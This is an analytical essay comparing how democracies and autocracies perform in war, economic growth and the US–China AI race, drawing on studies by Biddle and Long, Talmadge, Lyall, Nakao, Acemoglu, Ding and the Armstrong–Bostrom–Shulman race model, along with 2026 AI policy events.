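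Biddle and Long conclude that democracies fight well because they tend to have educated populations, peaceful relations between soldiers and politicians, and a Western culture. As with wealth, these conditions count as an advantage of democracy only if democracy helped to produce them.

The reversal also depends on including a measure of culture, the main religion of each side. Without it, democracy has no significant effect in either direction. The two most influential religious pairings are from Israel's battles against Arab opponents and from American battles against Japan and North Korea between 1943 and 1951. Biddle and Long accept that something other than culture may have decided these battles.

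The finding that democracy harms an army may also mostly reflect the German army's performance. Once the model attributes Israel's successes to religion, its estimate of democracy's effect depends largely on other battles. About 85 percent of the battles in the full data involve the United States, Israel or Germany, and the German army often inflicted heavy losses on democratic enemies.

Wealth is another possible explanation. Adding income per person to the same model makes the effects of education and of both religious pairings insignificant, although the estimate for democracy remains negative. A separate set of loss ratios, covering whole wars from 1816 to 1990, has no significant link with Polity scores. These results seriously challenge the claim that democratic soldiers fight better, but are weak evidence that these soldiers fight worse.

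Loss ratios also don't measure victory, since states have won wars with both high and low ones. The Soviet Union won the Winter War of 1939–40 despite losing more than five soldiers for each Finnish soldier lost. The United States won the Gulf War of 1991 and lost fewer than three soldiers for every hundred Iraqi soldiers lost.

### Why rulers weaken their own armies

Coups have the most stable effect of the political variables in Biddle and Long's models. But a coup is only a rough sign of trouble between a ruler and his army, because a ruler who fears one may prevent it by making the army less able to act, a practice called coup-proofing. He can promote officers for loyalty, rotate them before they build a following, divide the chain of command and stop units from communicating with each other.

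These measures also make it harder to fight a war. Modern armies need realistic training and constant communication for infantry, tanks, artillery and aircraft to work together, but the same training and communication could help officers organize a coup.

Caitlin Talmadge's *The Dictator's Army* (2015) explains why only some autocrats weaken their armies to guard against coups. She examines how armies promote officers, train soldiers, arrange command and share information. Rulers who mainly fear a coup will undermine these practices, while those who mainly fear a foreign enemy, or whose ruling party already controls the army, can let the army prepare for war.

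Talmadge compares North and South Vietnam, two autocracies that shared a culture and a recent history. South Vietnam's president, Ngo Dinh Diem, favoured loyal officers and divided their authority. At Ap Bac in January 1963, about 350 Viet Cong fighters held off a much larger South Vietnamese force that had armoured vehicles and helicopters, then escaped. Diem's own generals overthrew and killed him that November. In the North, the Communist Party firmly controlled the army, allowed demanding training and gave commanders more independence.

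The comparison shows that autocracies can differ greatly in how well they fight, but other causes may also have helped the North. Its soldiers could see themselves as fighting foreign domination, and Desch notes that nationalism has strengthened autocratic armies before, including those of Prussia and Spain between 1807 and 1815.

Talmadge's study of Iraq holds some of these differences constant by following one ruler. Saddam Hussein kept tight control over his commanders when he invaded Iran in 1980, and his army performed poorly. After Iran captured the al-Faw peninsula in 1986, he gave capable officers more freedom and let selected units train intensively. In April 1988 they retook al-Faw in less than two days. Iran's exhaustion contributed to the victory, but Saddam had also improved part of his army without making Iraq any more democratic.

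A strong ruling party can reduce the need for coup-proofing because it gives the leader another way to control the army. If the party can also remove him, he may be more cautious about starting wars and better prepared to fight them. The party can't have these effects if the leader dominates it. Stalin, who dominated his party, had much of the Red Army's high command shot or imprisoned shortly before the Winter War.

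The same question applies to China, whose defence ministry announced in January 2026 that it was investigating Zhang Youxia, the country's most senior general. If Xi Jinping is removing officers who bought their promotions, the army may improve. If he is removing potential rivals, Talmadge's theory predicts that their replacements will be loyal but less willing to act independently or report problems.

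### Unequal treatment inside armies

In *Divided Armies* (2020), Jason Lyall argues that soldiers from ethnic groups that the state has mistreated have less reason to fight for it and more reason to help each other escape. Commanders who distrust these soldiers may use simpler tactics or threaten to shoot those who retreat, which makes the army even less effective.

Lyall measures this with a military inequality coefficient. Each group scores 0 if the state treats its members as full citizens, 0.5 if it discriminates against them and 1 if it represses them violently. The coefficient is the sum of these scores, each weighted by the group's share of the army. An army with 60 percent full citizens, 30 percent from a group that suffers discrimination and 10 percent from a violently repressed group would score 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.25.

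Using data on 250 conventional wars from 1800 to 2011, Lyall found that more unequal armies suffered worse loss ratios and were more prone to mass desertion and defection. A state may mistreat a group because it already expects disloyalty, so some of the causation could run the other way. Lyall tries to address this by measuring treatment before the war and comparing otherwise similar armies.

Elections do not guarantee equal treatment. The United States segregated its army throughout the Second World War, and many Black citizens in the South could not vote. Leaders there answered to a majority that accepted discrimination. Limits on what a government can do to a minority may matter more for this part of military performance than competition for the majority's votes.

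### What changes after 18 months

Tocqueville thought democratic armies were weak at the start of a war and grew stronger as it went on. Bennett and Stam (1998), in *The Declining Advantages of Democracy*, found instead that in interstate wars from 1816 to 1990, democracies were more likely to win early on, but the advantage passed to autocracies after about 18 months. By then, democracies were much more likely to quit and more willing to accept a draw or a loss.

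Nakao (2022), in *Democratic Victory and War Duration*, counted the 33 interstate wars fought by democracies between 1816 and 2007. Democracies won 20 of the 26 that lasted less than 18 months (77 percent) and three of the seven longer ones (43 percent). This gap is weak evidence by itself that democracies do worse in long wars, because if the 23 victories were distributed at random among the 33 wars, three or fewer would fall in the seven long ones about one time in ten. The two world wars show that democracies can win long wars, at least in large coalitions.

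Even if the pattern is real, it does not prove that long wars weaken democracies. A democracy that chooses its wars carefully will usually plan for a quick victory, so a long war is a sign that the plan has failed, perhaps because the enemy was stronger than expected.

Nakao's basic model shows how a government might learn this during the fighting. Suppose a democracy starts a war 80 percent sure that it is the stronger side. If it is right, it has a 40 percent chance of winning in each round of fighting and a 50 percent chance of an indecisive result. If it is wrong, the chances are 6 percent and 80 percent. After T indecisive rounds, the probability that it is stronger is

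1 / (1 + 0.25 × 1.6^T)

The 0.25 is the initial odds that it is weaker (0.2/0.8), and 1.6 is how much likelier an indecisive round is if it is weaker (0.8/0.5). If victory is worth 100 and each round costs 20, the value of fighting one more round changes like this:

| Indecisive rounds so far | Chance that it is stronger | Value of another round |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 13.2 |
| 2 | 61% | 6.7 |
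| 3 | 49% | 2.8 |
| 4 | 38% | -1.1 |
| 5 | 28% | -4.6 |
| 6 | 19% | -7.5 |

The democracy fights four rounds and then gives up, although neither its army nor its public has weakened. An enemy who expects this has a reason to hold out.

Nakao then considers two other explanations. In one, the war is long because the democracy is losing and audience costs make its leader surrender too slowly. These costs fall as the public loses hope, so he gains by waiting. If each round's delay is worth 5 to him for this reason, he fights six rounds instead of four.

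The other explanation is that the length of the war causes the defeat. When a quick victory does not come, fewer soldiers are willing to take risks, and the army becomes less effective. This agrees with Reiter and Stam's finding that democratic armies' advantages in leadership, initiative and logistics shrink as wars lengthen. But the long wars they studied may have been harder from the start, so the decline could be partly another selection effect.

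It is difficult to tell the two explanations apart by looking at the strategies states choose, because both give democracies a reason to prefer fast, decisive campaigns and autocracies a reason to consider wearing a democracy down. *Democratic victory and war duration* (Nakao 2026), the published version of the paper, concludes that both explanations may apply. A better test would follow the same army month by month and check whether its performance falls before or after public support does.

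### Small wars

Gil Merom's *How Democracies Lose Small Wars* (2003) argues that democracies are particularly weak against insurgents because defeating an insurgency often requires brutality, and their educated citizens refuse to accept either the brutality or the casualties that a gentler campaign would involve. His cases are France in Algeria, Israel in Lebanon and the United States in Vietnam. France had largely broken the Algerian rebels' military strength by 1960, but conscription and reports of torture had turned many people at home against the war. Algeria became independent in 1962.

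These cases show how a democracy can lose a small war, but not whether an autocracy would have done better. Lyall tested this in 2010 with data on 286 insurgencies from 1800 to 2005. He matched wars fought by democracies with similar wars fought by autocracies and found no significant difference between the two in how often they lost or how long their wars lasted.

Lyall's and Merom's conclusions differ partly because modern democracies have often fought insurgents as foreign occupiers, which is hard for any regime. The Soviet Union failed in Afghanistan in the 1980s even though it censored the press and used extreme violence. Portugal's dictatorship fought in its African colonies for 13 years until its own officers overthrew it in 1974. Lyall's comparison is the stronger evidence about regime type, although Merom may still be right about why France left Algeria.

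### How Ukraine and Russia raised soldiers

Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine became the kind of long war in which Bennett and Stam expect democracies to lose their advantage. Ukraine raised soldiers mainly through conscription and Russia mainly through pay, almost the opposite of what one might expect.

Ukraine declared general mobilisation on the first day and barred most men aged 18 to 60 from leaving the country. After the early rush of volunteers ended, it needed to draft more people but was slow to do so. Parliament voted in May 2023 to lower the minimum draft age from 27 to 25, but President Volodymyr Zelensky did not sign the law until April 2024. A wider mobilisation bill attracted more than 4,000 amendments and took about four months to pass. The government resisted American pressure to draft men from the age of 18. Instead, in February 2025 it began offering 18- to 24-year-olds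 large bonuses for a year's service.

In September 2022 Vladimir Putin called up 300,000 reservists, and hundreds of thousands of Russians left the country. Over the next three years he avoided another mass call-up. Russia instead recruited prisoners and offered signing bonuses that in some regions exceeded 2 million roubles, several years' pay in the poorest places. Officials reported more than 400,000 new contracts in both 2024 and 2025. This suggests that Putin too worried about public reaction to a draft, even though he could not lose an election over it.

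Russia has not been careful with its soldiers, although the reasoning of Horowitz and colleagues implies that an army that pays so much for them should be. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, estimated in January 2026 that Russia had suffered about 1.2 million casualties, including as many as 325,000 dead, and Ukraine 500,000 to 600,000, including up to 140,000 dead. One explanation is that Putin decreed in September 2022 that contract soldiers could not leave when their terms ended. The state paid a market price to recruit them but could then use them like conscripts.

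On those estimates, Russia lost about two soldiers for each Ukrainian one. But Russia has roughly four times Ukraine's population, so Ukraine lost more relative to its size. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimated that Ukraine also spent a larger share of its national output on its military in 2024, at 34 percent compared with Russia's 7 percent. Ukraine raised its wartime levy on incomes from 1.5 to 5 percent that December, but it could not have kept up this spending without foreign aid.

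Ukraine's army and public showed signs of exhaustion. In January 2026 the new defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, told parliament that about 200,000 soldiers were absent without leave and that the authorities were looking for some 2 million people for avoiding mobilisation. In Gallup polls, the share of Ukrainians who wanted to fight until victory fell from 73 percent in 2022 to 24 percent in 2025. These figures are consistent with both falling military effectiveness and declining public support, yet the government kept fighting long after the 18-month mark. One likely reason is the threat to the country's survival, since Russia's terms included Ukraine giving up territory it still held.

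The war in Ukraine is a poor test of elected government because Ukraine's martial law forbids elections. Zelensky therefore stayed in office after his five-year term was due to end in May 2024. In March 2022 the government suspended 11 parties that it accused of links to Russia, and the main television channels began sharing a single news programme. The last Polity ratings, for 2018, had already placed both Ukraine and Russia at +4, among the mixed regimes, so a study using those ratings would treat the two as equally democratic.

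Ukraine's leaders still faced limits that Putin did not. Parliament had to approve each extension of martial law, usually for 90 days, and journalists continued to expose corruption in military purchasing. On 22 July 2025 parliament and Zelensky placed two anti-corruption agencies under the control of the prosecutor general, a presidential appointee. Thousands of people protested despite the war, and European governments objected. Nine days later, parliament voted to restore the agencies' independence, and Zelensky signed the law the same day.

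## Growth, innovation and the race in AI

In a rivalry that lasts for decades, how fast a country grows its economy and adopts new technology can matter more than how well its army fights. The United States and the Soviet Union competed for more than forty years without fighting each other directly. The United States and China are now competing over AI, where companies measure their leads in months.

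Supporters of checks on power expect these checks to help a country compete in growth, innovation and AI, because they protect investors and let people question a bad plan. Critics expect a government without such checks to move faster and put more resources behind one goal.

### Democracy and growth

Daron Acemoglu and three colleagues, in *Democracy Does Cause Growth* (2019), used data on 175 countries from 1960 to 2010 to compare countries before and after they changed regime. Countries often become democratic after an economic slump, so a simple comparison would credit democracy with the recovery. The model therefore controls for output in the previous four years. It estimates that democracy raises output per person by 0.787 percent at first, and that about 96.3 percent of a gain persists from one year to the next. In the long run the gains add up to

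0.787 / (1 - 0.963) ≈ 21 percent

Most of the gain from democracy arrives within 25 years. A 20 percent gain over that period adds only about 0.7 percentage points to annual growth, whereas China's output per person grew by roughly 8 percent a year for three decades after 1980. The average effect of democracy is far too small to predict how a particular autocracy will do.

Democracies' growth advantage over autocracies may be somewhat larger than official statistics suggest. In 2022 Luis Martínez compared reported growth with satellite records of night-time light and estimated that autocracies overstate their annual growth by about 35 percent. At that rate, an autocracy that reports growth of 6.75 percent would actually have grown by 5 percent.

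Tudor (2025), in *What Democracy Does . . . And Does Not Do*, concludes that most research finds democracy has a positive effect on growth, though nobody can rule out unmeasured causes. She adds that autocracies sometimes grow very fast, but their growth is more volatile.

Acemoglu and his colleagues classify each country as either democratic or not, so their result can't separate the effects of elections from those of limits on the leader. Christopher Blattman, Scott Gehlbach and Zeyang Yu come closer to doing so in *The Personalist Penalty*, which divides autocracies by how much power one person holds. They find that personalist regimes account for most of autocracy's poor growth record, while autocracies with stronger institutions grow about as fast as democracies.

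An older study points the same way. In 2005 Benjamin Jones and Benjamin Olken examined 57 leaders who died in office from natural causes or accidents. The timing of these deaths has little to do with the economy, so a change in growth afterwards is probably due to the change of leader. They found that growth changed after the deaths of autocrats, especially those with few constraints, but not after the deaths of democratic leaders. Growth rose in some cases and fell in others. An unconstrained ruler can evidently do an economy a lot of good or harm, and his country has no easy way to replace him if he does harm.

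China seems to fit this pattern, though its slowdown is weak evidence that personalist rule hurts growth. The country grew fastest under leaders who shared power within the Communist Party, and growth then fell from more than 10 percent in 2010 to about 5 percent in 2024, while Xi Jinping concentrated power. But countries usually slow down as they get richer, and China also had a shrinking workforce and a collapse in its property market.

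### Limits on the American state in the Cold War

In 1941 the political scientist Harold Lasswell warned that permanent danger could turn democracies into "garrison states" run by specialists in violence. Aaron Friedberg's *In the Shadow of the Garrison State* (2000) explains why the United States did not become one and argues that this helped it outlast the Soviet Union.

President Truman wanted almost every young man to go through military training, but Congress refused. Opponents of big government also resisted higher taxes and central planning of industry. Private contractors took over much of the weapons work that the armed forces had done in their own arsenals. President Eisenhower held down spending by relying on nuclear weapons. In Friedberg's view, these limits made the military effort light enough to sustain for decades and left more money and talent in the private economy.

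American military spending fell from about 14 percent of national output in 1953 to about 6 percent in the mid-1980s. Western analysts often estimated that the Soviet Union, with a much smaller economy, spent 15 percent or more of its output on the military in the 1980s. No Soviet legislature or business lobby could refuse the military's demands.

Central control also hurt Soviet innovation. Factory managers earned bonuses for meeting output targets, so they lost money if they stopped production to install a new process. In 1948 Stalin backed the agronomist Trofim Lysenko, who rejected genetics, and most Soviet research in the subject stopped for more than a decade. In the late 1960s the government told its computer industry to copy IBM's machines, which kept it years behind IBM.

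Friedberg's argument is easy to overstate, because the American government was deeply involved in research. It paid for about two-thirds of the country's research and development in the mid-1960s and bought most of the first integrated circuits for missiles and spacecraft. The limits on its power made it work through competing firms and universities, which could then sell the results to civilians.

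The Soviet Union also put the first satellite and the first person into orbit. A government that can concentrate resources may do very well when it knows what it wants to build, but it is at more of a disadvantage when nobody yet knows which technology will matter.

Matthew Kroenig extends the case to ancient history in *The Return of Great Power Rivalry* (2020). He argues that Athens, the Roman Republic, Venice, the Dutch Republic, Britain and the United States grew richer than their autocratic rivals, attracted more reliable allies and made better military decisions.

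Few of these states were democracies in the modern sense. Venice reserved political office for noble families, and Britain defeated Napoleon when most of its men could not vote. They all had a council or assembly that could refuse the executive, so Kroenig's cases are better evidence for constrained government than for elections. The cases are also mostly famous successes. Even so, Athens lost to Sparta, and Rome kept its empire for centuries after one-man rule replaced the Republic.

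### How China combined control with innovation

Jennifer Lind's *Autocracy 2.0* (2025) argues that China avoided having to choose between political control and advanced technology through what she calls smart authoritarianism. Its rulers gave up some control where growth required it and relied on quieter methods of repression elsewhere. Singapore had done something similar earlier. Many economists had expected China to face that choice because innovation seems to need open information, foreign contacts and property that the state won't seize, and an autocrat has reasons to fear all of them.

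China let private companies grow, sent students abroad and allowed its scientists to work with foreigners, while the Communist Party censored political debate and kept branches inside firms. In 2025 China entered the top ten of the United Nations intellectual property agency's Global Innovation Index for the first time.

A smart authoritarian's restraint is self-imposed, so he can drop it when he chooses. In November 2020, after the entrepreneur Jack Ma criticised financial regulators, the Chinese authorities halted the stock-market listing of his company Ant Group two days before trading was due to begin. In 2021 the government banned most for-profit tutoring in school subjects, which wiped out much of an industry, and no court or legislature could have stopped either decision.

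Such decisions are likely to discourage investors, and Chinese venture capital did shrink. Yet DeepSeek, a private laboratory that grew out of a hedge fund, released a model in January 2025 that came close to the best American ones. Lind is right that China's system can produce advanced technology. Its ability to keep doing so depends partly on whether a leader whom few people dare to contradict can tell when he has tightened control too far.

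### How far China is behind in AI

The best Chinese models that researchers compare are open-weight, meaning anyone can download and run their trained parameters, while the best American models are closed. The gap between open and closed models is therefore a rough measure of the gap between the two countries.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka 2026) puts the gap between the leading open model and public closed models at 93 days on 3 December. It takes an open model's score on an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis and counts the days since a public closed model first scored as high. The leading open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, matched a score that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 64 days before Moonshot released Kimi's weights, and another 29 days had passed since that release. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo,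 was 177 days behind.

Other measures give longer gaps. The research group Epoch AI found that open models had been four months behind on average since January 2026. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) put the lag at about 4.4 months, measured by the length of task a model can complete.

The lag is longer still in cybersecurity. In *Open-weight models trail closed models in cyber capabilities by 6–7 months*, an Epoch AI analysis from October 2026, Barry found that the best open model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched the best closed models of six to seven months earlier. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK's AI Security Institute measured a lag of four to seven months for two slightly older Chinese models. The lag had been six to ten months through most of 2025.

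The choice of test can greatly change the result. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reported that Kimi scored 55 on another Artificial Analysis index, two points above Claude Fable 5.1, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Only Claude Opus 5.5 scored higher, at 58. But developers can train their models to do well on public tests. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 benchmarks and found that open models trailed by four to six months on public benchmarks but by eight to ten months on those with private questions.

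All these measures leave out models that companies have built but not released. In a passage that appears in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. He can see his own company's unreleased work but not his Chinese competitors'.

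The tests also don't measure how many people each country can serve. The United States has received 72 percent of the world's AI computing power since 2022 and China about 10 percent, according to *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026). *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* (Krywko, 2026) reports that Moonshot stopped accepting new subscribers three days after it launched the earlier Kimi K3 in July 2026, because it had run out of computing capacity. A country can have a model almost as good as its rival's and still be unable to run nearly as many copies.

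A lag in days also doesn't show whether the follower could have reached the same level without the leader. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and another Chinese company, MiniMax, of using thousands of fake accounts to train their models on Claude's answers. If Chinese companies depend on copying, delaying the release of an American model will slow them too.

The follower in the AI race is already good enough for some purposes. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a test in which GLM-5.3 built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser. It used published security fixes that users of those versions had not yet received. Each attack cost about $1,000.

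### Spreading a technology or inventing it

Jeffrey Ding argues in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) that a lead in invention matters less than most governments think. Some technologies, such as electricity and computers, improve work in almost every industry, but only after firms have reorganised and trained people to use them. The country that spreads such a technology most widely gains the most, though spreading it may take decades.

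In the late nineteenth century Germany led the world in chemicals, one of the most advanced industries of the time. The United States nevertheless became the leading economic power. Ding argues that this happened because it spread machine tools and standard parts across many industries. It trained many ordinary mechanical engineers, while other countries had better scientists. A century later Japan led in consumer electronics and memory chips, but American firms made wider use of computers.

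Suppose country A's AI system raises output by 20 percent at the firms that use it, and those firms produce 30 percent of national output. A's national output rises by 6 percent. If country B's system is six months behind and raises output by only 16 percent, but the firms using it produce half of national output, B gains 8 percent. A's lead in model quality would then matter less than B's wider use of AI.

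In 2023 Ding found that China ranked much lower on measures of spreading technology than on measures of innovation. China's government has since tried to close this gap. Its "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 sets targets for the use of AI devices and agents of more than 70 percent by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030. Such targets can speed up adoption, but they can also lead officials to report that an office uses AI when its staff rarely use it.

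China may do better abroad. In *Three Models of Sino-American Competition for the Soul of AI*, Drexel (2026) thinks that low prices and experience of conditions like those in developing countries help China supply AI to them.

Ding's theory gives neither type of regime an automatic advantage. It favours countries with many competent engineers and close links between universities and industry, both of which elected and unelected governments can support. The theory may apply less well to AI than to electricity if AI systems start doing the research that improves them, because a lead in invention could then grow quickly.

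### What slowed American developers in 2026

An American AI company may face delays because the law stops the government from doing something useful, because the government restricts the company, or because the company holds itself back. Only the first kind of delay results from constraints on government, though people often blame democratic checks for all three.

Legal limits on the American government mostly protected AI developers from delay. The president can't create a licensing system for AI without authority from Congress, and Just Security, a website on national security law, argued that courts would quickly block an attempt to do so. Supreme Court rulings have left the federal government little room to regulate open-weight models, according to *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet* (Thorlin, 2026). It is also unclear whether a model's weights count as speech under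 the First Amendment (Vagle, 2026, *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*).

Limits on the state slow the building of data centres, since residents can object to planning decisions and sue. Data Center Watch, a research project, counted $64 billion in American projects that local opposition had blocked or delayed by March 2025. But the United States has far more computing power than China.

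**State control of firms.** The year's main government delays came from the executive. On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order on AI and cybersecurity, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It directed officials to design a voluntary framework under which developers would give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. The director of the National Security Agency would use a classified test of the models' cyber abilities to decide which ones qualified. The order states that it does not authorise mandatory licensing.

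Ten days later the Commerce Department imposed export controls on two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, because it feared that hostile users could get around their safeguards. The controls banned foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from using the models even inside the United States, so the company withdrew both models from everyone. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that the government first let more than 100 American companies and agencies use Mythos again. According to the Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's advanced Mythos and Fable models*, the government lifted the controls on 30 June, after Anthropic had added safeguards. General access to Fable returned on 1 July. Anthropic also promised to give the government earlier access to future models.

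OpenAI had planned to release GPT-5.6 to everyone on 26 June but limited it to a small group of partners at the government's request. The administration approved a wide release about 12 days later. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that companies could hardly refuse such requests after seeing what happened to Anthropic. The Center is a liberal think tank strongly critical of Trump, but the sequence of events supports its view.

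The administration finished the framework in August but did not publish it. In October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner 2026), an article on the legal website Lawfare, noted that outsiders still did not know which models the framework covered or whether companies could share them with allied governments. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, shares the worry about executive power. A government that decides when a company may start earning money from a model can demand other things in return.

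These delays are therefore poor evidence that checks on power slow a country down. The executive acted without a new law, in secret and within days. The lack of a proper licensing law may even have made its action clumsier, because the executive used export controls for a problem that also concerned users at home. The risk-analysis company RANE (2026) warned that such limits could slow American innovation and give Chinese rivals a victory.

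In November, Amodei (2026) set out principles for AI legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* and described steps his company, Anthropic, had taken without waiting for a law. One was to delay pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. StanislavKrym quotes his explanation that Anthropic wanted better security for the model's weights and better alignment, meaning that the model reliably does what its developers intend. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay.

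The table compares these periods with a lead of 93 days, the shortest of the estimates in days or months above.

| Delay | Who decided | Length | Share of a 93-day lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government access before release | Government and company | Up to 30 days | Up to 32% |
| Withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Government | 19 days | 20% |
| Limited release of GPT-5.6 | OpenAI, at the government's request | About 12 days | 13% |
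| Anthropic's training delay | Anthropic | At least 42 days | At least 45% |

The shares are only about half as large when measured against the cyber gap of six to seven months. It would also be wrong to subtract any of these delays from the American lead, because a company can continue its research while the government tests a model or keeps it off the market, and the 30 days may overlap with testing the company would have done anyway.

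The same is true of the training delay. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland 2026), a model from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, suggests that the delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, or about 3 percent of a 93-day lead, although Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly too low. Anthropic continued its other research, and its American competitors did not stop at all, so one company's delay sets that company back more than it does the country.

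A rule for every company would slow the country more. Amodei proposes that developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to help build its successors. Lifland estimates that, if this began in January 2027 and applied to every improvement, it would delay AI that matches the best human AI researchers by about two months, and AI that could do nearly all white-collar work by about 3.5 to 5 months. If the true American lead is three months and China keeps going at full speed, such a rule could eliminate that lead. If the lead is closer to a year, most of it would remain.

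### What slows Chinese developers

China's leaders face few legal limits on what they can do to AI companies. The state has used this freedom both to restrict developers and to help them.

A company that offers generative AI to the Chinese public must first pass a security assessment and register with the authorities, which amounts to a licence. Baidu showed its chatbot Ernie Bot to invited users on 16 March 2023 and opened it to the public 168 days later, on 31 August, when the first group of companies received approval. The wait was unusually long because the government was still writing the rules. By the end of 2024, 302 services had registered.

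China's rules require AI services to uphold "core socialist values" and cover training data as well as answers. *China's AI Governance Ambitions and Their Implications for Free Expression* (Calvet-Bademunt and Mchangama, 2025) reports that developers must in effect keep politically sensitive material out of their training data. Under a 2024 technical standard, companies should test their models with at least 500 questions that call for a refusal, and the models should refuse at least 95 percent of them. To stop companies from making models refuse everything, the standard also limits refusals to 5 percent on a separate set of acceptable questions.

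These demands take time and staff, but they do not seem to have severely weakened Chinese models. The rules exempt research that a company does not offer to the public, and most uses of AI, such as writing software, rarely involve forbidden political topics. Censorship probably limits what Chinese users can learn more than it limits how well the models write code.

The shortage of advanced chips looks like a much larger obstacle. The United States began restricting their export to China in October 2022 and has changed the rules several times since. This kind of delay has little to do with a state's own regime, except that China's rivals might have been less determined to hold back a country they trusted.

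Beijing has sometimes made China's chip shortage worse. In 2025 it discouraged companies from buying some of the chips that the American company Nvidia could still legally sell them, because it wanted China to develop its own. In August of that year, the *Financial Times* reported that officials had encouraged DeepSeek to train its next model on chips from the Chinese company Huawei. The attempt failed and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia's chips for training, which delayed the model. The delay may be worth it if the policy eventually gives China a chip industry that no foreign government can cut off. But DeepSeek's engineers could not easily refuse the officials' advice, which turned out to be wrong for them.

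State direction has helped China in other ways. The government has put large sums into chip factories, and the country builds power stations much faster than the United States does, which matters because data centres use so much electricity.

The gap between American and Chinese models is a poor measure of the effect of checks on power, because so many other things influence it. The United States was richer to begin with, attracts researchers from around the world, including China, and controls access to the best chips. China might already have caught up if it had the same supply of chips, or it might be further behind if it had no American models to copy.

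### Whether democracies need to win

In May 2026 Anthropic published scenarios for 2028 that contrast a world where the United States and its allies keep a clear lead in AI with one where China has caught up. Anthropic uses them to argue that democracies should protect their lead, mainly by denying China access to advanced chips and the abilities of American models.

The argument for a democratic lead is that if AI gives a large military and economic advantage, an authoritarian government that got it first could threaten other countries and have less reason to compromise. A democratic lead would also give developers time to make their systems safe. In his November essay, Amodei writes that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first" and calls a pause infeasible and undesirable. He also favours talks with China on AI safety, alongside continued export controls.

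Anthropic would profit from weaker Chinese competition, but that does not make its argument wrong. A more serious problem is that the argument treats the leading country and its government as the same thing. In 2026 the American executive branch was exercising unusual and secret control over private AI companies. A democratic lead is safer than an autocratic one only if the limits on the leading democracy's government hold.

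In January 2026, Colin Kahl, a senior Pentagon official under President Biden, criticized the idea of a single AI race and argued that neither the United States nor China is likely to achieve lasting dominance. Drexel reaches a similar conclusion, pointing out that Chinese companies follow a few months behind at much lower cost and that America's monopoly on nuclear weapons lasted only four years. On this view, American policymakers should focus more on how AI spreads and on rules that both countries could accept.

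The two sides disagree mostly about whether a short lead can become permanent. Drexel wrote in June that even many optimistic researchers had become doubtful about AI systems that rapidly improve themselves. That looks less reassuring now, because Amodei thinks AI may soon be able to build its own successors without human help. He proposed the waiting period to prevent this. If progress sped up enough, a three-month lead could mean a much bigger gap in ability than it does today.

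### Trading safety for speed

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled the danger of such a race in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013). Each team has some capability and chooses how much effort to put into safety, from 0 to 1. Safety effort slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety effort wins. The winner avoids disaster with a probability equal to its safety effort.

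A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 1 - e if its rival wins safely, and 0 if there is a disaster. Here e stands for enmity. When e = 0, a team does not mind who wins, and when e = 1, it considers a rival's victory as bad as a disaster.

Take two teams that know each other's capabilities, with the leader ahead by Δ. To overtake a leader whose safety effort is s, the follower has to cut its own to just under s - Δ. That gives it an expected payoff of about s - Δ, compared with (1 - e)s if it lets the leader win. It will overtake if

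s - Δ > (1 - e)s, or s > Δ/e

So the leader can make a safety effort of only Δ/e, capped at 1, and the chance of disaster is 1 - Δ/e. In the table, a three-month lead equals 0.25, on the assumption that dropping all safety work would save a team 12 months.

| Lead | Chance of disaster, e = 0.25 | e = 0.5 | e = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 0% | 50% | 75% |
| 6 months | 0% | 0% | 50% |
| 9 months | 0% | 0% | 25% |

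A longer lead makes the race safer, as Anthropic argues, and so does less hostility, as the other side argues. But a longer lead helps less if gaining it increases hostility. If the United States doubled its lead from three to six months in a way that raised enmity from 0.5 to 1, the risk would stay at 50 percent.

The paper also finds that having more teams can make a disaster more likely, and that teams take greater risks when they know more about each other's capabilities. The second finding is a reason for caution about publishing who is ahead. It is not evidence against inspections, because the model includes no agreements for an inspector to verify.

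The model's weakest assumption is that safety only slows a team down. Amodei says Anthropic's safety practices have helped it recruit staff, and that competitors then copied those practices, which he calls a "race to the top". A company whose systems behave reliably may also win more customers. These benefits offset the disadvantages of some safety work, but they are less likely to offset those of the most burdensome precautions, such as leaving a finished AI model unused for three months.

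The model's implications also depend on who counts as a team. According to Amodei, American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so the leading one has reason to cut corners even if China is a year behind. A government that could bind all its companies to the same rules would remove much of that pressure and leave only the foreign race. China's government can do this more easily than the American government, which would probably need a law. That could take months to pass, but it would be harder for the next president to abandon.

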